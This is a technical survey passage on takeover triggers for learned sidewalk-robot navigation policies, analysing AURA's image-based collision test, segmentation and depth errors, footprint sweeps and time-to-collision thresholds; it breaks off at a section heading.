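# When a human should take over from a learned robot navigation policy: collision-risk and instruction-compliance triggers

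## Learned navigation policies and the decision to hand over control

A learned navigation policy is a trained model that steers a robot from camera images. Several times a second, it takes the latest images and a goal or instruction and outputs a path for the next few seconds. A human is usually available to take over. Some delivery companies used to have a remote driver steer each sidewalk robot the whole way. According to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, almost all of them now let the robots drive themselves and keep supervisors who step in only when necessary. Broken sidewalks and unexpected construction still stall the robots, and one destroyed a bus stop in Chicago.

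A takeover trigger is a test for when the supervisor should step in. Many triggers check the policy's proposed path before the robot drives it, so this section begins with how those paths can go wrong.

### From camera images to a path

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) write the policy as a function, $\hat{A}_t = f_\theta(O_t, o_g)$. $O_t$ is a short sequence of images ending at the current time $t$, and $o_g$ is an image of the goal. The output $\hat{A}_t$ is either one waypoint, a point on the ground that the robot should reach next, or a sequence of waypoints.

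Other policies take the goal as a GPS point or a sentence instead of a picture. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MIMIC, a sidewalk policy whose inputs are 16 camera frames at five per second, the robot's recent positions and speeds, and the distance and direction of the next goal point. It outputs up to 40 waypoints at the same rate, each with a position and a heading, covering up to eight seconds of future driving. Such a sequence is called the predicted trajectory, and it can be checked because it exists before the robot moves.

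### How a learned policy goes wrong

A hand-written planner works from a map. It divides the ground into cells, marks each one as free or occupied (an occupancy grid) or assigns it a penalty for driving there (a cost map), and searches for a low-penalty path that stays clear of obstacles. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, write the clearance rule as $d(x_k, \mathcal{O}) \geq d_{\text{obs}}$, meaning that at every step $k$ the distance from the robot's position $x_k$ to the obstacles $\mathcal{O}$ must be at least $d_{\text{obs}}$. Such a planner fails when its map is wrong. It can also choose a path that satisfies the clearance rule but that people would object to, such as one that cuts in front of a pedestrian. But if the robot hits a box, an engineer can check whether the box was on the map.

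The usual camera-based policy contains no such rule. It is trained on many hours of human driving to output waypoints close to the ones the human drove. The training objective does not include obstacles, so a bollard affects the output only if drivers in the recordings tended to swerve when bollards were present.

Learned policies can perform poorly around unfamiliar objects. In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) put ten plastic boxes in an area of 3.5 by 2.8 meters and had NoMaD, a widely used policy, explore it 20 times on each of three robots. The robots traveled an average of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.9 meters before their first collision. Guerrier and colleagues ran five published policies down a straight corridor less than four meters long. Two never hit anything in three trials, two hit something in all three, and the fifth hit something in two. On a 28-meter loop through an office, four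 of the policies were tested ten times each, and the number of trials with a collision ranged from one to nine. Three or ten trials per policy is a small sample, but the spread is wide enough to show that a trajectory can look plausible and still be unsafe.

Errors also compound. When the robot drifts a little, its camera shows a view that careful human drivers seldom produced, so the next prediction rests on less training data and tends to be worse. He and colleagues addressed this by synthesizing views from drifted positions and pairing them with the way back. Their policy still needed 4 operator interventions on a 400-meter route, compared with 19 for an earlier policy called CityWalker and 11 for CityWalker retrained on their data.

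Some failures involve no collision. In another of Guerrier's tests, the robot had to leave by one door and enter the third door on the left, while its built-in controller kept it from hitting things. In all five trials, NoMaD signaled that it had arrived, with an average of 8 meters of the 20-meter route still to go, because the doors looked too much alike.

Hand-written planners are not necessarily safer than learned policies. In a dense simulated obstacle field, *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) reports that a classical planner, TEB, collided in 37.5 percent of runs, while a learned policy reached its goal in 87.3 percent. However, that learned policy took a local cost map as input, which gave it geometric information that a camera-only policy lacks.

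A policy's own confidence may not give reliable warning of a collision. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six instruction-following agents in simulated buildings. Between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of the runs counted as successes included contact, meaning that the simulator had to cut a movement short. They then measured how well various signals predicted contact in the next three actions, using the chance that a risky moment scores higher than a safe one (0.5 is a coin toss). Signals from the policies' own scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, and the direction of the relation changed from agent to agent. A simple clearance measurement from depth images ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. The networks may still contain signs of risk in their internal layers, but the scores that these agents expose are a weak basis for a trigger, and a separate check on the path looks more promising.

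### Who decides: the human or the robot

Shared control is any arrangement in which a human and an automatic controller both influence one robot's motion. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) places it between full remote control and full autonomy. *Human-Robot Shared Control for Humanized End-Effector Teleoperation* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and defines it more narrowly, as human and machine contributing at the same time. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compares this narrower form with taking turns, which the broader definition also covers, and reports similar outcomes on a simulated telepresence robot. In the turn-taking condition, the operator presses a button and drives. In the other, the operator uses a joystick to change the robot's path while the robot keeps driving itself.

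A takeover is a form of turn-taking in which a human temporarily controls the robot instead of the policy. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements for choosing when this happens. The paper is about training, where a human corrects a policy while it learns, but the distinction also applies to robots at work.

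In a human-gated handover, a human watches the robot and decides when to step in, using knowledge that the robot lacks. During street trials in Zurich, the operator of a robot running *WayTrace* (2026), a system for long urban routes, paused it at a tram crossing to check for a tram, because the system cannot yet react to trams. The operator has to watch closely even through long stretches when nothing happens, and can do little else in that time. People also differ in what they wait for before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress. Those signs are adequate for detecting a stuck robot, but they do not help an operator stop a robot that is about to hit somebody.

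In a robot-gated handover, the robot runs a test and asks for help when the result is positive. The human can do other work in the meantime, but relies on the test to detect when a takeover is needed. The trigger can fire when no takeover is needed (a false alarm) or fail to fire when one is (a miss). The same paper by Cai, Peng and Zhou shows one of each in driving-simulator runs, with a trigger that fires when the policy's uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. In one run, a car ahead turned sharply right and the trigger did not fire, although the human expert judged that a takeover was needed. In another, it fired on a curve that the expert thought the policy could handle.

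Both errors do harm beyond the single event. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) points out that frequent requests add to the operator's workload and can lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding properly to alarms. If the robot asks too rarely, the operator loses track of what it is doing, and it may fail beyond recovery. A miss is also worse here than under human gating, because there may be nobody watching the screen when it happens.

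### AURA: a sidewalk robot with both kinds of check

The running example is AURA (Assistive Urban Robot Autonomy), a system from April 2026 that combines a collision test with a check on the human's wishes. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) designed it to reduce the human effort in long sidewalk trips. They object that in most earlier systems, the human who steps in has to work the same low-level controls as the policy, at the same pace. In AURA, the human says where to go and the policy, which builds on MIMIC, does the driving. Ma and colleagues call this "shared autonomy"; it is shared control in the sense used above.

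The robot is a wheeled delivery machine from Coco Robotics, one of the companies that relied on remote drivers. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported in February that Coco's next model would operate without remote drivers. For the AURA trials, a front camera supplied the images and a 4G link carried the video to an operator's desk. The operator had a mouse and keyboard for instructions and a joystick for manual driving.

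AURA has two modes. In autopilot mode, the policy receives the past three camera frames and a goal taken from sparse GPS points, and it puts out waypoints that follow the sidewalk and avoid obstacles. The takeover mode is for moments when GPS is unreliable, the goal is ambiguous or the situation is beyond the autopilot. The human then gives an instruction in one of three forms:

- a short text, such as an order to yield to pedestrians
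- a rough path drawn on the live video
- an arrow that sets speed and direction

The instruction replaces the GPS goal for a limited time, and the policy still computes the waypoints. AURA's "takeover mode" therefore gives the human less control than a takeover as defined here, in which the human drives. The human uses the joystick to drive.

Ma and colleagues place what they call a judgment module between the policy and the robot's wheels. The module holds back each new trajectory while it applies two triggers. The first tests whether the path overlaps obstacles in the camera image. The second uses a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and answers in text) to compare the path with the one the human wanted. The robot then drives the path, or the policy receives an instruction and tries again, or, if the path breaks a critical safety condition, the human takes over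 completely. Ma and colleagues describe using the module on recorded video. Their street trials covered 16 routes with a total length of about 2.8 kilometers. For these trials they describe interventions under human safety supervision, so the street results are evidence about the policy more than about the triggers.

### Will it hit something, and is it the path the human wanted?

The two triggers are meant to catch different failures, and robots do fail in both ways. *NavWAM* (2026) compares three navigation systems on a real robot over the same 24 tasks and gives each failed run one label. "Drift" means the robot wandered away from where the goal image pointed, and "collision" means it touched an obstacle or the operator stopped it for safety. The first system failed 13 times by drift and 7 times by collision, so a collision test alone would have missed most of its failures. The second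 failed 3 times by drift and 7 by collision, and the third failed 3 times by drift and 2 by collision.

A robot told to turn right and stay on the sidewalk reaches a street corner where a bicycle is locked to a post on the inside of the turn. If the policy proposes going straight over an empty crosswalk, the path passes the collision test but goes the wrong way. A right turn through the bicycle's back wheel would follow the instruction, but the robot would crash. It could hit the wheel even if the line of its path missed it, because a collision depends on the robot's footprint, the area of ground its body covers at each position along that line.

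A path that swings wide around the bicycle and then turns right should pass both tests, but whether it does depends on the instruction the human gave. If the human quickly drew a line on the screen straight through the bicycle, the sensible path departs from that line, and a strict comparison would produce a false alarm. A test of instruction compliance, meaning whether the predicted trajectory does what the human asked, therefore has to allow some deviation. AURA instructs its judge to accept minor deviations. It also instructs the judge to look for collisions, so its two triggers overlap in practice.

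### What the human can still do

False alarms and misses are defined by whether a takeover was "needed", which is hard to judge because the policy keeps predicting new paths. AURA updates five times a second, so if a trajectory clips the bicycle three seconds from now, the policy will make about 15 more predictions before the robot gets there, and any of them may go around it. A trigger that fires on the first bad path can therefore raise a false alarm even if following that path would have caused a collision. Waiting to see whether the next few paths are better leaves a human less time to act.

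The time a supervisor has to take over depends on the robot's speed. Suppose the bicycle is 6 meters away and the supervisor needs two seconds (an assumed figure) to notice the alert, understand the picture and move the joystick. At a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, the robot reaches the bicycle in four seconds, which leaves two for braking or steering. Coco's new model can travel at 13 miles per hour, or 5.8 meters per second, on streets and bike lanes. At that speed it reaches the bicycle in about one second, before the supervisor can move the joystick. Calling a human is then the wrong response to a correct alert, because only an automatic stop could help. With the wrong turn over the empty crosswalk, the same two-second delay causes only a short detour, provided that the crosswalk stays empty.

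A human who responds in time may still be unable to help. Jiang and colleagues train a tunnel-exploring robot to ask for help, and they penalize an alert if the robot explores no new ground after the human responds, even if the robot really was stuck.

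## Testing the predicted path for collision in the camera image

AURA's collision trigger draws the predicted trajectory onto the latest camera frame and measures how much of it lies on things the robot cannot drive over. This needs no map or measured distances, so it suits a robot that steers by camera. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a similar test for orchard robots. Leaves, glare and water on the lens could spoil the distances measured with a robot's pair of cameras, but a single camera was enough to count the pixels where a pedestrian overlapped the robot's drivable space.

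### From a path on the ground to a share of pixels

Ma and colleagues begin by projecting the path into the image. The robot's front camera has a fisheye lens, so software first straightens the picture. The pinhole camera model then gives the place of any point in it. For a point $X$ meters to the right of the camera, $Y$ meters below it and $Z$ meters ahead, the pixel column $u$ and row $v$ are

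$$u = f_x \frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f_y \frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels, and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the pixel straight ahead of the camera. Dividing by $Z$ makes distant things appear smaller. The software projects the robot's footprint along the path this way, and the set of pixels it covers is the mask $M_p$. For their training images, Ma and colleagues draw four seconds of driving. The examples below assume the same duration for the collision test.

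Next, a segmentation model sorts the image's pixels into categories. AURA uses OpenSeeD, from *A Simple Framework for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation and Detection* (2023). "Open-vocabulary" means a user can name the categories in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The pixels in impassable regions, such as obstacles and walls, form the mask $M_f$.

The test then computes the share of the path that is impassable,

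$$r = \frac{|M_p \cap M_f|}{|M_p|}$$

where the vertical bars count pixels. If $r$ is more than 0.10, the system flags the frame as requiring a takeover. Ma and colleagues do not explain why they chose 10 percent, and it is hard to tell from the number alone how close an obstacle has to be.

### What 10 percent means in meters

The numbers in this example are assumed, not measured on AURA. The ground is flat, the camera is level and 0.6 meters high, and the segmentation is perfect. The policy keeps proposing a straight path 0.6 meters wide. The camera sees the ground from 1 meter ahead, and the path ends at 5 meters, four seconds away at 1.25 meters per second.

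At distance $z$, a strip of width $w$ is $fw/z$ pixels wide. The ground there appears $fh/z$ rows below the horizon, where $h$ is the camera height, so a short stretch $dz$ takes up $fh\,dz/z^2$ rows. The image area of the strip from $z_1$ to $z_2$ is therefore

$$\int_{z_1}^{z_2} \frac{fw}{z}\cdot\frac{fh}{z^2}\,dz = \frac{f^2wh}{2}\left(\frac{1}{z_1^2}-\frac{1}{z_2^2}\right)$$

The bracketed term is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96 for the whole path. The first visible meter contributes 0.75 to this total, or 78 percent of the mask, while the last two meters contribute 0.071, or 7.4 percent.

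A wall across the path 3 meters ahead covers everything from 3 to 5 meters in the image, which is 7.4 percent of the mask, so the test does not flag it. The test flags the wall only when the robot is about 2.7 meters away, where the covered fraction of the mask, $(1/d^2 - 1/25)/0.96$ for a wall at distance $d$, reaches 0.10.

A tall pole 0.1 meters wide, in the middle of the path, covers much less. Its image is $0.1f/d$ pixels wide and overlaps the path from the pole's base up to the row where the path ends. The ratio is

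$$r = \frac{(0.1/d)(1/d - 1/5)}{0.288}$$

where 0.288 is half the path width times 0.96. It reaches 10 percent at about 1.55 meters.

A curb 0.1 meters high at distance $d$ hides only a short stretch of the path. The line of sight over its top edge meets the assumed flat ground at $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ times that distance, so the face of the curb covers the path from $d$ to $1.2d$ in the image. If the segmentation marks the face as impassable, the ratio is $0.318/d^2$, and the test flags the curb when it is about 1.8 meters away.

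The 10 percent threshold therefore acts as a distance threshold, but the distance changes with the shape of the obstacle and the length of the path:

| Path ends at | Wall | Pole | Curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m | 1.9 m |
| 5 m | 2.7 m | 1.55 m | 1.8 m |
| 10 m | 3.0 m | 1.7 m | 1.8 m |

The lower edge of the picture affects the timing even more. If the camera saw the ground from 0.5 meters instead of 1 meter, the extra half meter would make up most of the mask, and the test would not flag the wall until it was 1.5 meters away. Tilting the camera down to see more of the ground would therefore make the trigger fire later.

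These are fairly late warnings. At 1.25 meters per second, the robot reaches the pole about 1.2 seconds after the flag, which is less than the two seconds assumed earlier for a supervisor's reaction. Other obstacles do worse:

- If the pole stands 0.2 meters off the center line, the robot still hits it, but the path narrows toward the horizon and most of the pole's image falls outside it. The test flags it at about 1.1 meters.
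- A 10-centimeter cube, roughly a loose cobblestone, never covers more than about 8 percent of the mask. The test never flags it.
- The curb drops out of the bottom of the picture as the robot approaches, and the ratio falls below 10 percent again at about 0.9 meters. At 1.5 meters per second and five checks per second, that leaves about three frames in which the test can catch it.

### Counting the pixels differently

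One fix is to weight each pixel by the area of ground it covers, which is proportional to $z^3$ for a pixel at distance $z$. With this weighting, $r$ becomes the share of the path's actual area that an obstacle covers or hides. With the same threshold, the test now flags the wall at 4.6 meters and the pole at about 3.1 meters.

At a distance of $d$ meters, the curb hides $0.2d$ out of 4 meters, which is more than 10 percent only while the curb is more than 2 meters away. The flag would therefore turn on at 4.6 meters and turn off at 2, when it matters most. The weighting also gives a pixel at 5 meters 125 times the weight of one at 1 meter, so a few mislabeled pixels in the distance can trigger the flag.

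*Sem-NaVAE* (Olguín and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2026) scores points along the path instead of pixels. It projects 12 waypoints, one second apart, onto a segmented camera image and multiplies the cost of each by 0.8 for every step into the future, so the last counts about a twelfth as much as the first. The designer sets how quickly the weight falls, whereas in AURA the camera's perspective determines this. But *Sem-NaVAE* uses the score only to choose between candidate paths, after a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) has ruled out those that would collide.

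It seems better still to test each future position separately, because the robot collides if any one of them hits an obstacle. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) score predicted paths for sidewalk robots this way in *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D–3D Learning*. They take ten positions, half a second apart, and draw a circle of 0.4 meters radius around each on a top-down map with 10-centimeter cells. If any cell under the circle contains an obstacle, that position counts as a collision. A position that touches a wall therefore counts as a collision, however few pixels the wall covers in the image. On their test set, 2.79 percent of positions were collisions for a policy trained on paths alone, and 2.37 percent for one that also learned to predict the map.

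One wrongly labeled cell is enough to cause a false alarm. At 1.5 meters per second, the circles are 0.75 meters apart and overlap, but at the 5.8 meters per second of Coco's new model, they would be 2.9 meters apart, with gaps of about 2 meters that a person could stand in. A faster robot would therefore need more positions. The scheme also does not count curbs as obstacles.

The main difficulty is making the map. Ma, Lin and colleagues built theirs afterwards from lidar recordings, and used it to grade paths rather than to stop a robot. A robot with one camera would have to make the map from its own images. *Lightweight Machine Learning-Driven Monocular Sidewalk Path Extraction for Embedded Micromobility Navigation* (2026) compares finding a sidewalk path in a top-down view with finding it in the camera image. The whole process took 416 milliseconds in the top-down view and 17 in the image.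 Most of the difference came from the path search, which a collision test does not need; making and cleaning the top-down view took only about 16 milliseconds. The more serious problem was that a single camera showed too little of the ground to fill the map reliably.

A designer could also compute $r$ in the image for each footprint separately. In the worked example, though, a footprint 0.6 meters long at the far end of the path makes up only about 1 percent of the mask, so its ratio depends on few pixels.

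### When the labels are wrong

The analysis so far assumes perfect segmentation. OpenSeeD was trained on the general image collections COCO and Objects365, and its developers tested it on street and driving scenes without further training. But a sidewalk robot's camera is lower than a car's and has a fisheye lens. Ma and colleagues give no error rate for OpenSeeD on their images, so the nearest evidence comes from other models.

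In the closest match, Ma, Lin and colleagues tested SAM3, a newer open-vocabulary model, on fisheye images from sidewalk robots. Without extra training, it did fairly well on people and vehicles but worse on roads, sidewalks, crosswalks and curbs, and it could not find gutters at all. Training it further on 4,830 labeled images clearly improved its results on the ground categories, but labeling the images took about 20 people a month.

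*Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (2026) found a larger gap. Two language-driven models with their original weights scored 0.31 and 0.33 at marking drivable regions, while models trained for the task scored about 0.88. These scores are intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area covered by either, so 1 is perfect. The task was harder than AURA's because the right answer depended on the robot type and an instruction. Even so, a general model without extra training looks like a weak basis for a safety test of the ground surface.

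Trained models still make dangerous errors, such as labeling road as sidewalk. In *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) trained five types of model on pictures taken at chest height to guide blind pedestrians. The model that made this error least often still had an error rate of 7.9 percent, and it did not have the best average accuracy. A robot builder who picks a model by average accuracy may therefore get more of these errors. In *Passable for Whom?* (2026), a sidewalk-barrier detector correctly identified 75 percent of obstacles in a small set of images.

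A segmentation model's confidence may not be much help in spotting its bad masks. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) compared masks from SAM, a widely used segmentation model, with 126 hand-drawn outlines. The true IoU averaged 0.78, but SAM's estimates averaged 0.95, and the correlation between the two was only 0.57.

The test raises false alarms when the model labels shadows or grass as obstacles. Errors close to the robot count for more because nearby ground fills more pixels. In the worked example, the nearest 5 centimeters of visible ground make up 10 percent of the mask. If the model mislabels a shadow that extends half a meter along the path, the test flags it from just under 2 meters away, earlier than it flags a real pole.

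Olguín and Ruiz-del-Solar rescore the current path as new images arrive, so a shadow that looked like an obstacle from afar can later be classified as pavement. This correction may come only when the robot is close to the shadow. Their segmentation model also needs about 400 milliseconds per image, while AURA's five checks per second allow only 200 milliseconds each. Combining several frames also helps, as a later section discusses.

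Grass is a different problem, since the label may be correct and the robot may still be able to cross it. Olguín and Ruiz-del-Solar give pavement a cost of 0, grass 2 and walls 3. Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, propose an average weighted by the model's confidence. If $S_{ijk}$ is the confidence that pixel $(i,j)$ belongs to category $k$, and $c_k$ is the cost of that category, the cost of the pixel is

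$$C_{ij} = \sum_k S_{ijk}\,c_k$$

They have not tested this on a robot. Somebody has to choose the costs, and averaging them can hide a danger. With the costs above, a pixel that is 30 percent likely to be wall and 70 percent likely to be pavement scores 0.9, less than half the cost of grass.

A garden hose, wet concrete or a patch of ice won't be marked as impassable in the image unless someone has listed it as a category. A longer list helps but can take more computing. SAM3, for example, accepts one phrase per run, and Ma, Lin and colleagues needed 39 phrases for their sidewalk scenes.

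The alternative is to mark the walkable surface and treat everything else as blocked. The hose then counts as an obstacle even if nobody anticipated it, but a manhole cover or a pile of leaves may count as one too. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) uses a small version of SAM to find walkable ground, which worked on park paths and snow-covered sidewalks but failed when the robot started facing a wall. Milo's developers avoid this by not starting the robot there, but a collision trigger has to work in front of a wall.

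**Glass.** A glass door can show the floor behind it, and the model may label that floor as drivable. Measuring distance does not reliably solve this. *Valerant* (2026), which maps game worlds, checks for collisions against a reconstructed 3D model, but the check can miss reflective or featureless walls because the reconstruction omits them. Valerant therefore also checks the raw depth image. Laser scanners may also get no reading from very shiny surfaces. An ultrasonic sensor detects glass at short range, but it is one more part to install and maintain.

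### When the ground is not flat

Projection can fail even if every label is correct. The waypoints give the robot's future positions on the ground but not the ground's height there, so the software has to assume a height.

Suppose a wheelchair ramp with a slope of 1 in 12 begins 1 meter ahead. If the ramp goes up, the projected path lands too close to the robot and is too narrow. Its far end, which should be 5 meters away and 0.6 meters wide, falls on a part of the ramp 3.4 meters away and is only 0.4 meters wide. The test then misses obstacles near the robot's sides and doesn't flag a wall until it is 2.2 meters away, instead of 2.7. If the ramp goes down, the projected path lands too far away and is too wide. The test then flags the wall at 3.7 meters, and it can also flag a hedge or bench that the robot would pass safely.

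**Drop-offs.** When the camera is 0.6 meters above the ground, a 15-centimeter step down 2 meters away hides the first half meter of the lower ground. The image shows sidewalk, then a thin line, then road, with nothing raised above the ground that could be labeled as an obstacle.

The usual fix is to measure the height of the ground. Olguín and Ruiz-del-Solar build an elevation map from lidar, find the highest point under the robot's footprint at each waypoint, and discard a path if the climb from one waypoint to the next is too steep. Their formula gives a negative angle for a step down, so the path passes however large the drop is. A robot that can fall off a curb therefore also needs a limit on descent.

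**Overhanging objects.** A branch over the path seldom causes a false alarm in the image, because anything higher than the camera appears above the horizon and the software, which assumes flat ground, always draws the path below the horizon. A branch that the robot would pass under can overlap the drawn path only if the ground ahead drops enough to put the branch lower than the camera. Branches are a bigger problem in top-down maps, where a branch can occupy the same cell as the ground beneath it. Ma, Lin and colleagues therefore ignore everything above 1 meter.

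The image test can miss obstacles that hang above the ground. A barrier arm at 0.8 meters would hit a robot that is 1 meter tall, but the arm is higher than a camera mounted at 0.6 meters, so it never overlaps the robot's projected footprint in the image. Projecting the robot's whole body would catch the barrier, but the projection would also overlap buildings in the background, so the test would need to know how far away they are.

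A path that passes behind an object can look like a collision in the camera image. In the street-corner example, a good path swings around the locked bicycle and then turns right behind it, so its last waypoints overlap the bicycle's pixels. Olguín and Ruiz-del-Solar point out this problem and give such waypoints a fixed medium penalty instead of the full obstacle penalty. But the image alone does not show whether a waypoint is behind the bicycle or inside it, so real collisions also get the medium penalty. This is acceptable in their system because the lidar has already removed the colliding paths, but AURA's test has no such backup.

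### Adding depth

Distance measurements would settle the bicycle case. *Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control* (2025) uses them on a drone. The controller projects the drone's center and corners at each future position into a depth image, in which every pixel holds a distance. If the position is about as far away as the surface measured at that pixel, it counts as a collision. If it is well behind the surface, the controller assumes the space is free, which lets the drone plan a way around obstacles but can also lead it into a second obstacle hidden behind the first. *SketchPlan* (2025), also for drones, combines the last ten seconds of depth images into one cloud of 3D points, which keeps an obstacle in the test after it leaves the picture but, on a sidewalk, might also keep a person who has walked away.

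Both systems carry a depth camera. A robot with an ordinary camera can estimate depth with a neural network, but these estimates are sometimes badly wrong. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had depth estimates within about 25 percent of the true distance. The best model failed on 7.7 percent of images. In 78.8 percent of the failures across all models, the estimated scene had the right shape but the wrong scale, so everything appeared closer or farther away than it was.

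In principle, a single known length is enough to correct a scale error, and the height of a robot's camera is known. *UrbanVGGT* (Tan and Zhang, 2026) tested this correction by measuring sidewalk widths in about 300 street-view images from Washington, D.C. It reduced the average error of one model, Metric3Dv2, from 1.36 to 0.42 meters. But the error of UniDepthV2, which had been the most accurate model without correction, rose from 0.29 to 0.44 meters. The best method tested had an average error of 0.25 meters, which is large for a robot 0.6 meters wide that has to determine whether it fits through a gap. The images came from a car-mounted camera 2.5 meters above the ground, so a sidewalk robot may do better or worse.

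Estimated depth is also weakest on some of the things the image test misses. In a comparison of depth models on street scenes, *MapAnything* (2025) shows one model reproducing a traffic light pole in fine detail and another leaving it out completely. The pothole study compared a small depth model with a depth sensor on 95 potholes, where the sensor measured a typical step of 17 millimeters. For 85 percent of the potholes, the step the model predicted was no larger than the noise in the road surface, and the predictions did not correlate with the real depth. A curb is several times higher than these steps, so the result does not directly apply to curbs.

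Learning the 3D scene from sidewalk data does not yet solve the problem either. The camera-only model of Ma, Lin and colleagues was the best of six in their comparison, but on a grid of 10-centimeter cubes its IoU was 0.13 for curbs, 0.15 for pedestrians and 0.08 for general obstacles. IoU is a strict measure here, since an object placed one cube too far away can score close to zero. The drop at night is harder to explain this way. The average IoU of a version trained with 3D labels only from daytime scenes fell from 0.19 to 0.09. For a trigger that has to detect poles and curbs, a depth sensor seems worth its price.

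### People who move and robots that do not

The test assumes that people stay still. A pedestrian half a meter wide in the path triggers it at about 2.7 meters. If that person is walking across at 1.2 meters per second, they clear the path in about 0.9 seconds, while the robot needs about 2.1 seconds to reach them, so the alarm is false unless they stop. The test also misses a person about to step into the path from the side, because they don't yet overlap the mask. To avoid both errors, the robot has to predict where people will be at each moment along the path. This requires tracking them over several frames, and the predictions can be wrong. The tests based on time to collision in the next section take this approach.

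When the robot is stopped, it has no path to test, so $M_p$ is empty, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the software needs a separate rule. AURA's prompt for its vision-language judge includes the rule that if the image shows no path, the robot is stopped and there is "no collision risk". This is reasonable for walls and poles, but wrong if the robot has stopped across a bike lane or on a crosswalk with a car approaching. A better rule would check where the robot is standing and what is moving toward it. The front camera would not be enough for this, because a car or bicycle can come from the side or from behind.

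## Collision tests that use distance, time and reachability

The distance at which AURA's image test fires depends on the shape of the obstacle and the angle of the camera. Tests in meters or seconds avoid this problem but need more information. The simplest needs a map of nearby obstacles. Others also need the robot's speed and braking power, the movements of people nearby, or a model of every maneuver the robot could make.

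### Sweeping the footprint along the path

A footprint sweep checks the predicted trajectory against an occupancy map of the robot's surroundings, usually from a lidar or a depth camera. It works like the circle test that Ma, Lin and colleagues used to grade paths, but with the robot's actual shape. If the robot's center is at $(x, y)$ and its heading is $\theta$, a point on its body $a$ meters in front of the center and $b$ meters to the left lands at

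$$(x + a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta,\;\; y + a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta)$$

The path fails if any cell under the footprint contains an obstacle. In the earlier example, the image test flagged a pole 0.2 meters off the center line only when the robot was 1.1 meters away. If the pole is on the map, a footprint sweep flags it at 5 meters, as soon as the path reaches it.

The heading matters because most robots are not round. Suppose the robot is 0.6 meters wide and 0.8 meters long, so its sides are 0.3 meters from its center and its corners are 0.5 meters away. It can drive straight past a post 0.4 meters to the side of its center, but if it turns on the spot there, a corner hits the post. A designer could replace the rectangle with a circle of radius 0.5 meters, which covers the robot at every heading. The test would then reject a gap 0.8 meters wide, although the robot could drive straight through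 it.

Errors in the map require a safety margin, which has a similar drawback. With a margin of 0.25 meters on each side, the robot needs a gap of 1.1 meters.

A sweep also doesn't measure urgency. It flags the pole four seconds before the robot would reach it, when the policy still has time to propose a better path.

### Time to collision and stopping distance

Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. If a robot drives at 1.5 meters per second toward a person 6 meters away who is walking toward it at 1.2 meters per second, the closing speed is 2.7 meters per second and the time to collision is about 2.2 seconds. If the person walks away at 1.5 meters per second or faster, the robot never reaches them.

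Whether 2.2 seconds is enough depends on the brakes. A robot with speed $v$, a delay $t$ before it starts braking and a deceleration $a$ needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $v$ = 1.5 m/s, $t$ = 0.2 s (one interval between AURA's checks) and $a$ = 1 m/s², the stopping distance $d$ is 0.3 + 1.125, or about 1.4 meters. At 5.8 m/s, the top speed of Coco's new model, $d$ is 18 meters with the same $t$ and $a$.

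Dividing $d$ by $v$ gives the shortest time to collision at which the robot can still stop, $t + v/(2a)$. This is 0.95 seconds for the slower robot and 3.1 seconds for the faster one. A fixed two-second threshold would therefore trigger earlier than necessary at walking pace and too late at full speed.

By the same formula, if the image test triggers braking only 1.1 meters from the off-center pole, the robot still hits the pole at about 0.8 meters per second. If a human has to apply the brakes, $t$ must include the human's reaction time. With the two seconds assumed earlier, $t$ becomes 2.2 seconds and $d$ becomes 4.4 meters. Two thresholds therefore seem sensible, one at 4.4 meters to alert the human and one at 1.4 meters to stop the robot automatically.

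### Predicting where people will be

For moving people, the test has to compare positions at the same moment. If $p_r(\tau)$ is the robot's position $\tau$ seconds from now and $p_h(\tau)$ is the pedestrian's, the test fires when

$$\lVert p_r(\tau) - p_h(\tau) \rVert < R$$

for any $\tau$ along the path, where $R$ is the sum of the robot's radius and the person's. The simplest prediction assumes that the person keeps walking at the same velocity.

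Suppose a person is 4.5 meters ahead of the robot and 3.6 meters to its left, walking right at 1.2 meters per second. If the robot drives at 1.5 meters per second, both reach the same spot in three seconds. A footprint sweep over the current map misses this collision because the person is still far from the path. Comparing where the robot and the person will be at each moment catches it. This comparison also removes the image test's false alarm over a person who is already crossing, because that person will be 2.6 meters to the side when the robot arrives.

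The prediction becomes less certain further into the future. If the person's velocity could differ from the estimate by up to 0.3 meters per second in any direction, their predicted position in three seconds could be off by up to 0.9 meters. A person half a meter wide could then be anywhere in a circle 2.3 meters across. The robot has to avoid the whole circle, which may fill the sidewalk, or accept some risk of collision.

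### The point of no return

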